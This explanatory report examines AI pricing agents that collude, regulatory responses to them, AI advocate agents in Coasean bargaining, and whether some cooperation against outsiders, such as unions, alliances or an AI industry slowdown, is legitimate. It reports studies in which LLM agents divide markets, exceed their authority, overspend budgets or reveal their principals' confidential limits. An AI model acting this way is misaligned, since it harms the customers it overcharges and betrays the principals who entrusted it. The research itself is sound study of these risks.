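*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) tested strict rules in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where agents had an assigned job, could also rescue victims they came across, and had to stay out of hazardous areas. A utilitarian agent broke the rule most often, because it entered hazardous areas to rescue people. Agents with a built-in rule never broke it, and one that combined the rule with utilitarian reasoning rescued more victims than an agent with either alone. In the version of the task that produced these results, crossing a hazard also took extra time, so obeying the rule often helped. The purely rule-bound agent completed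 81% of its assigned tasks, compared with 73% for an agent that ignored both the rule and the victims. Obeying the rule had this advantage in the rescue task, but in the duopoly it costs the firms money.

### A written ban compared with an enforced rule

An easier way to constrain language models is to write the constraint into their instructions. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with an enforced rule in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold two products. They could see past prices, quantities and profits but couldn't talk to each other. They could still divide the market by each specialising in a different product.

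The experiment had three versions. In the ungoverned market, the agents were told only to maximise long-run profit. In the second, they also received a notice prohibiting collusion, market division and cuts in output to raise prices. The notice included a warning that regulators might be watching but listed no penalties. In the third, a separate program checked the firms' output for suspicious patterns and could issue warnings, take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, or suspend a firm. The agents saw their status every round, with advice on how to restore it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the other two, and ran each version 90 times.

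They classified each run from 0, for no evidence of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion.

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of collusion | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini paired with itself colluded more with the ban than without it (3.60 against 2.93). The enforced rule reduced average collusion in all six pairings. It took 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one of these.

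Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the result to deterrence. A firm that only wants profit will comply if the chance of a penalty times its size at least equals the gain from colluding. In the duopoly of the earlier calculations, each firm gains 112.5 per round, so with a one-in-four chance of detection the penalty would have to be at least 450. This avoids the objection about disloyalty, since the agent still serves its principal and complies because it is profitable. But it also makes the rule a price rather than a true side constraint, because an agent that could earn more than the expected penalty by breaking the rule would do so.

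The comparison has two weaknesses. The enforced rule came with updates and specific advice, such as diversifying across products, so some of its effect may come from better instructions rather than the fines. The collusion levels also measure how far each firm specialises and how concentrated each product's output is, which are two of the patterns the program penalised. Agents could therefore lower their score by spreading production across both products, whether or not prices fell.

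An earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, on which this one is modelled, shows that firms can specialise without harming customers. Each firm often made about 80 units of the product that was cheaper for it to make and 5 of the other. By that experiment's demand curve, the resulting 85 units of each product would sell at 57.50, while independent rivals would charge about 63.30. The scale would classify this market as severe collusion even though customers would pay less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report the firms' profits but not the consumer surplus, and the lower profits under the enforced rule partly reflect the fines. Their experiment therefore shows that enforcement changed how the agents divided the market, but not how much customers gained.

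A smaller study, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), measured prices directly, on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents averaged 0.569 when given instructions that had led to high prices in earlier work. A warning that the market was being monitored reduced the average to 0.242, and a penalty that grew with the overcharge reduced it to 0.080. Garra didn't tell the agents about the penalty, which they could notice only through their profits, so better instructions can't explain its effect. The study used one model and seven runs for each condition, and Garra calls the results exploratory.

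Written instructions against collusion can also push prices too low. When Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, told pairs of GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices went from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to cost. The agents gave up nearly all their principals' profit, far more than a rule against collusion requires. Each condition had only five runs. The effect of a ban may also depend on its wording and on the game, since what appears to be the same model colluded more under the written ban in the Cournot market. Keppo and colleagues doubt that firms would want to add such an instruction, or that a regulator could check whether they had.

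## Letting affected outsiders bargain

An inclusive objective and a side constraint both require someone, usually a developer or a legislator, to work out what outsiders stand to lose. Another approach is to let the outsiders join the negotiation, in person or through an agent, and say for themselves what they would pay to avoid the harm or accept as compensation for it.

### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase made the classic case for such bargaining in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In one of his examples, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm, where a third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer gone, and the rancher will keep it only if it earns him more than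 that. The herd is the same size under either law, though the law determines who pays.

The Coase theorem, as George Stigler later named it, generalises the example. If everybody knows who holds which rights, and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights. If an outcome is inefficient, somebody can always propose a payment that makes everyone better off. Coase believed that real bargaining does have costs, and he spent much of the article on what courts should do when those costs are high. He also pointed out that protecting the farmer's crops harms the rancher, so a court can only decide who bears the harm.

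### What the customers would pay

The duopoly's efficient outcome is 90 units, which gives the customers 4,050 and the firms nothing, against 1,800 for each side under rivalry. The firms would therefore want at least 1,800 to switch, and the customers would pay up to the 2,250 they gain. (The payment has to be a fixed sum, such as an annual membership fee, because a charge on each loaf would just raise the price again.)

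If the firms can legally form a cartel and do so before the talks begin, they will want at least 2,025 to switch, and the customers will pay up to 3,037.5. Output still rises to 90 units, as Coase would predict, but the customers pay more for it. The table shows the results if the two sides split the gain from each deal evenly.

| Starting point | Least the firms accept | Most the customers pay | Payment with an even split | Customers keep |
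|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers have a right to buy at cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,050 |
| Rivalry | 1,800 | 2,250 | 2,025 | 2,025 |
| Lawful cartel | 2,025 | 3,037.50 | 2,531.25 | 1,518.75 |
| Threat to make only 30 units | 1,800 | 3,600 | 2,700 | 1,350 |

Being allowed to form a cartel raises the firms' income from the bargain by about 506, even though they never charge the cartel price. This is more than the 225 that forming the cartel would add to their joint profit.

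They can do better still by threatening something that would also hurt themselves. Suppose they commit to making only 30 units unless the customers pay. They would earn 225 less than a cartel if they carried out the threat, but the customers' surplus would fall to 450, so the customers agree to pay 2,700. The outcome is efficient in every row of the table, so efficiency doesn't protect the customers from threats. Paying people not to do harm also attracts others who want to be paid. If a town pays two bakers to keep bread cheap, a third may open to collect the same payment.

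The law deals with this by ruling out some bargaining positions in advance, which is why blackmail and price-fixing are illegal. So even when outsiders can bargain, somebody still has to choose the baseline, meaning what the firms may do if the talks fail.

A bargain between some of the people affected can also leave the others worse off. Suppose again that each unit releases smoke that does 40 worth of damage to the neighbours. When firms and customers agree to go from 60 units to 90, they together gain 450, but the neighbours suffer another 1,200 of damage. If the neighbours could bargain too, the three groups would settle on 50 units, fewer than under rivalry.

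### How AI agents could make bargaining affordable

If the starting point is rivalry, the payment comes to between 1.80 and 2.25 for each of the 1,000 customers, so the average customer gains at most 0.45. That is too little to justify an evening of negotiating. Economists use the term "transaction costs" for the effort of finding the other side, negotiating, and enforcing the agreement. These costs are the usual reason people leave pollution and noise to governments.

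Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI agents could cut these costs enough to change this. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an advocate agent that negotiates for them all day, using detailed information about their preferences. If a family has a child with asthma, their agent quotes diesel lorries a high price to use the street. A lorry's agent then either pays the family and their neighbours or reroutes the lorry. When a woman in labour needs to use the same street, the residents' agents drop the price to zero because the residents want her to get through.

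The same technology would let dispersed people act together. In another of Krier's examples, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and name a single price. If that worked, small groups would lose much of their advantage in organising.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives a more cautious account of the same change. Agents may soon learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. An agent also won't settle early out of boredom, and it can start sooner and run many negotiations at once. But the chapter builds on Coase's earlier work on why firms exist, and it deals with people who want to trade, not people harmed by somebody else's trade. It also warns that making these tasks easier creates new externalities. For example, when agents make it easy to apply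 for jobs, employers receive more applications than they can sensibly read.

Public money already funds this idea. Obadia (2026) sets out a programme for ARIA, a British government research agency, in which AI agents represent people faithfully in negotiations.

Individual copyright holders might be the first outsiders to benefit from agents that bargain for them. By April 2026, rights holders had signed about 280 licensing deals with AI companies, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026). One, between OpenAI and News Corp, was reportedly worth more than $250 million. But a novelist or illustrator whose work is in the same training data is usually too small a rights holder to be worth negotiating with. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that agents bargain for such people over access, credit and payment. They also expect these agents to cause problems,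 including collusion.

### What cheap negotiation does not remove

Private information can obstruct a deal even when talking is easy. Suppose a workshop has the right to run noisy machines in the evening. The evening's work is worth between 0 and 100 to the owner, and quiet is worth between 0 and 100 to the neighbour, with every value equally likely. Each knows only their own figure. The owner has a reason to exaggerate how much he would lose by stopping, and the neighbour has a reason to play down how much she minds the noise.

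Suppose each writes down a price, and they split the difference if her offer is at least as high as his demand. In the best-known equilibrium of this game, they agree only when quiet is worth at least 25 more to her than noise is to him. A deal would be worthwhile half the time, but they make one only 28% of the time and lose about a sixth of the possible gain. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other procedure does better in this example if both sides take part voluntarily and nobody else puts in money. More generally, if neither side can be sure that a deal is worthwhile, no such procedure produces every worthwhile deal.

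This result still holds with faster agents, because it depends on what people know and want. Krier suggests cryptographic methods that let agents use preferences without revealing them. These could prove that an agent is reporting what its principal said, but not that the principal told the truth. An agent that had monitored the neighbour's sleep for a year might offer better evidence, if she were willing to share it.

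Joseph Farrell's *Information and the Coase Theorem* (1987) compares private bargaining with an official who imposes a decision without knowing what it is worth to either side. Both the official and the bargainers will make mistakes, and the Coase theorem can't show whose are worse. In the workshop example the bargainers do better, because always ordering quiet would produce no gain on average. But if quiet were nearly always worth more than the noise, the official would rarely be wrong to order it.

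Large groups make the problem worse. Imagine that a factory would gain 2,500 from polluting a town of 1,000 people, half of whom would lose 1 each and half 3. The total harm is 2,000, so a deal could benefit everyone. But nobody can tell which residents would lose 3, and no single resident's claim is likely to decide whether the deal goes ahead. So they all claim 3, and the factory refuses because the total of 3,000 is more than it would gain. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone can refuse, the chance of agreement in such cases can fall towards zero as the group grows, however the parties organise the negotiation.

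To discourage residents from demanding absurd sums, Krier suggests that homeowners could form a club in which each privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single offer to the developer. Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same amount if the developer accepts. That is true only for people whose figure doesn't set the price. Suppose three homeowners would accept 10, 10 and 40, and the project is worth 90 to the developer. The lowest equal payment all three would accept is 40 each, or 120 in total, so the project fails even though the homeowners would lose only 60 between them. If the project were worth 150, the third homeowner could claim 50 and get it. When the project is worth 90, the club could overrule him and pay everyone 30, but then he would lose 10 and the deal would no longer be voluntary.

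He also suggests taxing the price that a homeowner claims, and requiring anyone who blocks a project to compensate the people who would have benefited. Either remedy might work, but both limit the right to refuse, so a government would have to impose them.

People can also decline to join the group. "Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?" by Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson (2000) models this choice. People first decide whether to take part, and those who do then bargain perfectly at no cost. If the model is applied to the duopoly, a customer gains 2.25 from the lower price under rivalry whether or not she contributes, as long as the others raise the 1,800 that the firms want. Raising it takes 800 customers, so her choice matters only if exactly 799 others have joined, and then she would pay 2.25 for a benefit of 2.25. She therefore stays out, and her agent's speed makes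 no difference because she decides before the bargaining starts.

It could help if the firms sold cheap bread only to members, but clean air can't be restricted this way. Agents could also promise to join if enough others do, but a customer can still tell her agent never to make such a promise. This is why governments pay for clean air out of taxes.

Wealth affects the result even when everyone takes part honestly, because what people will pay depends on what they have. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs the cash now. Krier would like governments or charities to provide basic agents for people who can't afford one, as they provide public defenders, and he would settle questions about the character of a neighbourhood by equal votes instead of bids. These proposals are sensible, but a free agent only helps people bargain better,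 so a tenant with an excellent agent still can't outbid her landlord. Krier also leaves some harms out of the market entirely. Nobody should negotiate with someone who wants to release a pathogen, for example, and he expects the state to forbid such acts, define rights and enforce contracts.

### Speaking for people who cannot appoint anyone

An advocate agent needs a principal who can instruct it. Babies, animals, people with advanced dementia and people not yet born can't do that. Others could give instructions but don't know that they are affected. For example, an exclusive contract may shut out a newcomer who hasn't founded a company yet.

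Courts have dealt with a version of this problem for centuries. When a case affects a child or an adult who can't make legal decisions, the court can appoint a guardian ad litem, a person who looks after their interests in that one case. American bankruptcy law extends the idea to people who can't yet be identified. Before a court shields an asbestos company from future claims, it has to appoint a representative for the people who may bring them.

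These arrangements work because a judge oversees them. The judge decides that the absent person needs a representative, chooses one who is independent of the other parties, and can reject a settlement. An AI advocate for a river valley's future residents would need similar oversight. Somebody would also have to specify what those residents want, since the advocate couldn't ask them as a guardian can ask an older child. If the factory supplied the advocate, it would have an interest in supplying a weak one. Shahidi and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in shopping, where an agent provided by a platform may steer customers towards choices that benefit the platform.

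Whoever appoints the advocate also decides which outsiders are affected enough to have one. This approach therefore moves the decision about whose welfare counts from the agents' objective to the choice of who is represented in the talks, where the same disagreements arise.

### Experiments with agents that bargain for someone

Researchers have begun to test how well agents represent their principals. The four tests below include only parties to the deal, not outsiders whom it could harm. They can therefore help show whether outsiders could rely on an advocate, but not whether outsiders would be safe without one.

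In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over electronic devices, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent had a budget. They then compared pairings of models on 39 negotiations that had ended in a deal for every pairing compared, with DeepSeek-R1 against itself as the baseline. Buyers who used a weaker model against DeepSeek-R1 paid 1% to 2% more, while sellers who did so received 9.5% less on average, and 14% less with GPT-3.5. Because the comparison adds up dollars, the results mostly reflect the most expensive goods.

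Some agents also did not follow their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases. Others revealed the buyer's budget to the seller, and the seller raised the price to match, sometimes above the list price. Most of these models are now old, but the gap between a merchant's large model and the small one on a customer's phone may well persist.

AI agents traded real people's goods in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then traded on Slack without consulting them. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. Everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, in two of them, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees exchanged the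 goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Opus, the better model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus agent sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 for the same bike when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

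The employees mostly didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave a score of 4.05 to deals by Opus and 4.06 to deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Customers who can't tell that an agent is poor have no reason to abandon it, so competition may not drive out poor agents as Krier expects. The participants were volunteers from an AI company who knew each other, and Anthropic didn't set up the market to be especially competitive, so the results may understate what happens between strangers.

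*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests whether agents keep the duties that agency law imposes on human representatives. An agent must not accept terms worse than its principal's limit, exceed its authority or reveal confidences, and it should be honest and diligent. The test has 1,764 scenarios, such as disputing a medical bill or recovering a deposit. Across 17 openly available models, 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty. Depending on the model, agents achieved the right outcome without breaching the duties of loyalty, authority or confidentiality in 6% to 75% of episodes.

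Revealing a limit sharply reduces an agent's gain in this test. A simple rule-based agent captured 70% of the available gain, but it captured none when Liu added one sentence stating the least its principal would accept. This happened because Liu programmed the other side to offer exactly the stated limit and hold to it, which is harsher than today's language models tend to be. Models disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of episodes. Agents could also ask their principal before agreeing to something doubtful, a safeguard that an advocate for future residents wouldn't have.

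The last test, *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), concerns agreements that agents write for themselves. Two players try to cross a small board of coloured squares, and moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour. Players score only if they reach the far corner, where they get 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Players could promise to use their own chips for each other's moves and then break the promise.

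Without contracts, the pairs earned 77% of the highest possible joint score. When they could negotiate a contract that software carried out automatically, they earned 89%. A contract written in ordinary language, with another model judging what it covered, could be worse than no contract. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 46% of the time with such a contract, 61% with none and 79% with the automatic kind. Players with a written agreement often thought it was enough and turned down further trades that they needed.

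On half of the boards, one player can finish alone and the other can't, so the weaker player is much like an outsider who depends on somebody else's goodwill. Giving up a chip loses the stronger player 5 points, while the help can raise the weaker player's score from nothing to around 70, so a payment could easily leave both better off. Without contracts, no model found such a deal. Automatic contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and left the stronger player's about the same, often because the two agreed to pay for an equal number of each other's squares. Those terms were generous to the weaker player, and a firm that has told its agent to maximise profit would probably want something in return.

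## The case that some cooperation against outsiders is legitimate

When workers form a union and agree not to work below a certain wage, their employer pays more despite having no part in the agreement, just as customers do when two bakers agree on a price. Many people would still protect the workers' agreement and ban the bakers'. If they are right, harm to an outsider isn't enough to condemn an agreement, and an agent that refused every agreement that harmed outsiders would sometimes help a stronger party against a weaker one.

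### Galbraith's countervailing power

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the best answer to economic power is to build up "countervailing power" on the other side of the market. Trade unions have it against large employers, and chain stores have it against large food companies. According to Econlib's summary of the argument, giant firms had replaced small ones in much of the American economy, but large unions offset their power and so protected consumers.

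George Stigler objected in 1954 that Galbraith hadn't explained why two powerful sides would eliminate a monopoly gain instead of sharing it. Suppose a single firm, with the costs and customers of the earlier duopoly, sells everything through a single chain of shops. Their joint profit is highest, at 2,025, when customers pay 55. If they can divide it with a lump-sum payment, a stronger chain gets a larger share, but customers still pay 55. If several chains each force the firm's price down to 30 and then compete for shoppers, customers pay about 30 plus the cost of running the shops. Customers then benefit because the chains compete with each other, but Galbraith had thought competition was no longer enough.

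### A union and a single employer

The argument is stronger for unions, because a powerful employer can waste value as well as take it. Suppose each worker's output is worth 40 to the only employer in a town, and that attracting $L$ workers takes a wage of

$$w = 10 + L.$$

The employer hires 15 people at a wage of 25. To attract a sixteenth, it would have to pay everyone 26, which would add 41 to its wage bill, 26 for the new worker and 1 more for each of the other 15. Economists call such an employer a monopsonist. It hires fewer people to keep the wage down, much as a cartel produces less to keep its price up.

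Now suppose the workers form a union and refuse to work for less than 30. Hiring one more person no longer raises anyone else's pay, so the employer hires all 20 people willing to work at that wage.

| Wage | Workers hired | Workers' gain | Employer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (employer decides) | 15 | 112.50 | 225 | 337.50 |
| 30 (union wage) | 20 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 40 (employers compete) | 30 | 450 | 0 | 450 |

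The workers' gain is their pay minus the least they would have accepted. It rises by 87.5, of which 75 goes to the 15 people who already had jobs and 12.5 to the five new ones. The employer loses 25, so the combined gain of the workers and the employer rises by 62.5. The town's shoppers probably gain too, because 20 workers produce more than 15 do.

The result reverses if the union asks for too much, because this employer hires nobody at any wage above 40. It also reverses if employers already compete for workers. Suppose there are many employers, and the value of an extra worker starts at 70 and falls by 1 with each person hired. Competition then leads to a wage of 40 and 30 jobs. A union wage of 50 cuts this to 20 jobs. The workers who keep their jobs together gain 200, the ten who lose theirs together lose 50, and the employers lose 250, so the total falls by 100. In this market the union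 works like a cartel and harms some workers as well as employers.

The case for a union depends partly on how much power employers have over wages. Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022), in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*, estimated that the average American manufacturing plant pays a worker about 65 cents for each extra dollar the worker brings in. The employer in the example pays about 63 cents before the union forms and 75 afterwards. Such estimates rely on assumptions about how factories turn labour into output, and an average is a poor guide to any one employer.

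More direct evidence comes from mergers, which change the number of employers while the workers stay the same. Prager and Schmitt (2021), in *Employer Consolidation and Wages*, found that wage growth slowed after American hospital mergers when they greatly reduced the number of competing employers and the workers had skills specific to hospitals. In other cases, mergers had no clear effect. Wage growth slowed less where unions were strong, as Galbraith would have predicted.

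### What the law exempts

American law protects unions regardless of how powerful the employer is. Section 6 of the Clayton Act of 1914, reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Antitrust laws not applicable to labor organizations* (2017), declares that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce". It exempts nonprofit labour and farming organisations from antitrust law if they exist for mutual help and lawfully pursue "legitimate objects", but it doesn't define "legitimate".

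The Supreme Court set one limit in 1945, in a case about New York's electrical workers. Their union had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere, which raised wages, profits and the prices customers paid. The Court held that workers could combine against their employers, but that a union loses its antitrust exemption when it helps businesses monopolise a market.

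Bargaining power matters more in European law. Freelancers count as businesses under competition law, so an agreement among them about fees could be an illegal cartel. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Union competition law to collective agreements* (2022) cover self-employed people who have no employees. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes two ways their agreements can be protected. Competition rules don't apply to collective agreements by freelancers whose situation is comparable to that of employees, for example because they earn at least half of their working income from one client. Other freelancers may still bargain together if the client is clearly more powerful, and Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission has said it "will not intervene" in such cases. A client generally counts as powerful enough if it has ten or more staff or annual turnover above €2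 million.

These thresholds are crude, but a freelancer can check them without estimating anyone's welfare. They cover only agreements about working conditions, so a group of freelance translators can ask an agency for better pay but can't divide its clients among themselves.

### Alliances and the security dilemma

Defensive alliances between states also seem at least as easy to justify as trade unions. Suppose two small states promise to fight together if a larger neighbour attacks either of them. The neighbour loses whatever it could have gained by threatening them one at a time, but it has no right to that gain.

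The neighbour may have a stronger complaint if the allies also share bases and add troops, because both could also be used in an attack. The neighbour can't be sure what the allies intend, so it may look for an ally of its own. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Each state's attempt to become safer makes the others feel less safe, and their responses can leave everyone worse off, like the two rival pairs in Montero's example.

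Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the danger depends on whether defending is easier than attacking, and on whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Fixed fortresses don't threaten anyone across the border, but a tank division might. A treaty can similarly reduce the danger if the allies promise to help each other only when attacked.

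The evidence on whether such promises keep the peace is mixed. *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (Leeds, 2003) found that a state was less likely to become the target of a military dispute if allies had promised to defend it, and more likely if the potential attacker's allies had promised to help or stay out. *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers, 2015) compared states before and after they formed alliances. It found no general deterrent effect and concluded that defensive alliances tended to provoke war before the nuclear age. States often seek allies because they already expect trouble, so it is hard to separate the effect of an alliance from the danger that led to it.

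### AI companies that agree to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies to players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a company that slows down alone can expect its rivals to overtake it.

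Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps, which he later summarised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, industry and democratic governments would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. He expected the companies to need a narrow antitrust waiver before they could discuss the pace with each other.

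On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reports that the subscribers object to companies replacing competition with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

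In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the lawyer Felstead (2026) explains why the companies could face antitrust liability. American courts condemn some agreements without considering any justification, most notably agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output. An agreement to stop developing and releasing products looks like a limit on output. Even a court willing to weigh benefits against harms might refuse to count safety as a benefit. When engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law.

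Felstead also points out that a pause works only if companies commit to it, tell each other when they stop, check that the others have stopped and punish cheating, but these steps are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Companies could instead each sign a separate contract with an auditor who decides when to pause. He thinks this is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. A law requiring a pause would largely remove the problem, because companies obeying it would not be conspiring.

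The subscribers would prefer that each company slow down by itself, but that raises the same dilemma that led to the agreement. Still, companies have sometimes slowed down alone. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. A leading company can evidently withstand a short delay, but nobody has tested a long one.

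Critics also doubt the companies' motives. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that the rules would burden new companies more than established ones. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). These objections show that the companies might gain from a slowdown, but not that the public would lose. A useful test would be whether the companies would still want the agreement if it did nothing for safety.

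The legal position has changed little since October. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord that has them meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the accord might serve as the waiver Amodei wanted. In November, a judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate its case from the others' (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The same month, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements like the accord (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help, and one warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that limit competition.

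Amodei's sequel, published on 30 November, puts more weight on legislation. Ya Libnan reports that he suggested requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and letting the government block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

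The plan also affects countries that aren't part of it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* observes that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. It describes a model of a two-player race in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Restricting the laggard's chip supply doesn't solve the problem in that model, but the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more worried about a catastrophe. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Chinese critics have called the plan a "Cold War playbook". As with a military alliance, a measure that the members consider protective can look like an attempt to keep a rival down.

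### Five tests of legitimacy

The table applies five possible tests to the bakers' cartel, the union that faces a single employer, a defensive alliance and the proposed slowdown.

| Test | Cartel | Union | Alliance | AI slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does total welfare rise? | No | Yes | If it prevents more war than it provokes | If it prevents enough harm |
| Are the members weaker than those who pay? | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
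| Is the agreement public? | Usually not | Yes | Usually | Partly |
| Did those who pay do wrong first? | No | Not necessarily | Sometimes | No |
| Is it allowed by a rule nobody could reasonably reject? | No | Probably | If it is truly defensive | Disputed |

We can use total welfare to distinguish the cartel from the union and to explain why a union can go wrong. But by that standard, the cartel that cuts its costs enough to raise the total by 1.5 is acceptable, even though its customers lose almost 600. We also can't use the standard to judge the slowdown. If slowing down cost companies and users $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the slowdown would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. Experts disagree about that chance by far more than one point, and a delay could also postpone new medicines.

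A test of relative power fits people's sympathy for unions, but the weaker side can make someone even weaker pay. If two small bakers fix their prices in response to a supermarket chain, their customers bear much of the cost. The New York electricians had the same effect on people who bought electrical equipment. The test therefore has to compare the cooperating members with whoever ends up paying. That comparison counts against a slowdown by AI companies, even if it would save lives, because the companies are much stronger than their subscribers.

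Openness allows those who stand to lose to object, organise or go to court. The subscribers could sue so quickly because, according to their complaint, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Not all of it was public, since OpenAI's policy chief later said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But publishing an agreement doesn't make it harmless. Europe's lawful cartels, for example, harmed their customers. Secrecy can also be justified, as when workers organise quietly at first because they fear dismissal.

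A prior wrong by the outsider can justify cooperation against it that would otherwise be wrong. Customers may boycott a cartel, and states may ally against an invader. The response should be proportionate to the wrong and fall on whoever committed it. This test does little to justify the union, since an employer that pays 25 for work worth 40 may have broken no law or promise. It can also prolong a feud, because each side usually remembers an earlier offence by the other.

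The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed the last test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Roughly, an action is wrong if any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. We decide whether someone's objection is reasonable by comparing it with other individuals' objections to the alternatives, without adding up small complaints from many people.

This comparison has to consider more than money. In money alone, the employer has the largest single complaint, because the union costs the employer 25 and gives no worker more than 5. A worker could reply that 5 is a fifth of her wage, while 25 is only a ninth of the employer's profit. The bakers' customers have a harder case to make, since each loses about 0.79 from an agreement that brings each firm 112.5. Their best reply is that Scanlon's test applies to general rules, not single agreements. A rule that allowed this cartel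 would allow others, and someone who bought from 1,000 such cartels would lose about 790.

Scanlon's test explains more of the cases than the others, but it leaves much to judgement. A subscriber's complaint about a slower chatbot is weak compared with the complaint of someone who would die in an AI disaster. But a patient also has a strong complaint if they would die waiting for a treatment that faster AI might have found. People who accept Scanlon's approach disagree about how much to discount a complaint when the harm is only possible. Critics also suspect that the word "reasonably" already contains the moral answer the test is meant to produce.

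### What an agent could check for itself

An agent invited to join an agreement can check some of the facts that bear on whether it is legitimate. These include whether the members are competitors, whether the terms limit what they sell, and whether the cost falls on the other side of the bargain or on people outside it. The agent can also ask whether it may show the terms to its principal and to the people who would pay. An agent acting for an EU freelancer could also check how much of her income comes from one client and how many people that client employs.

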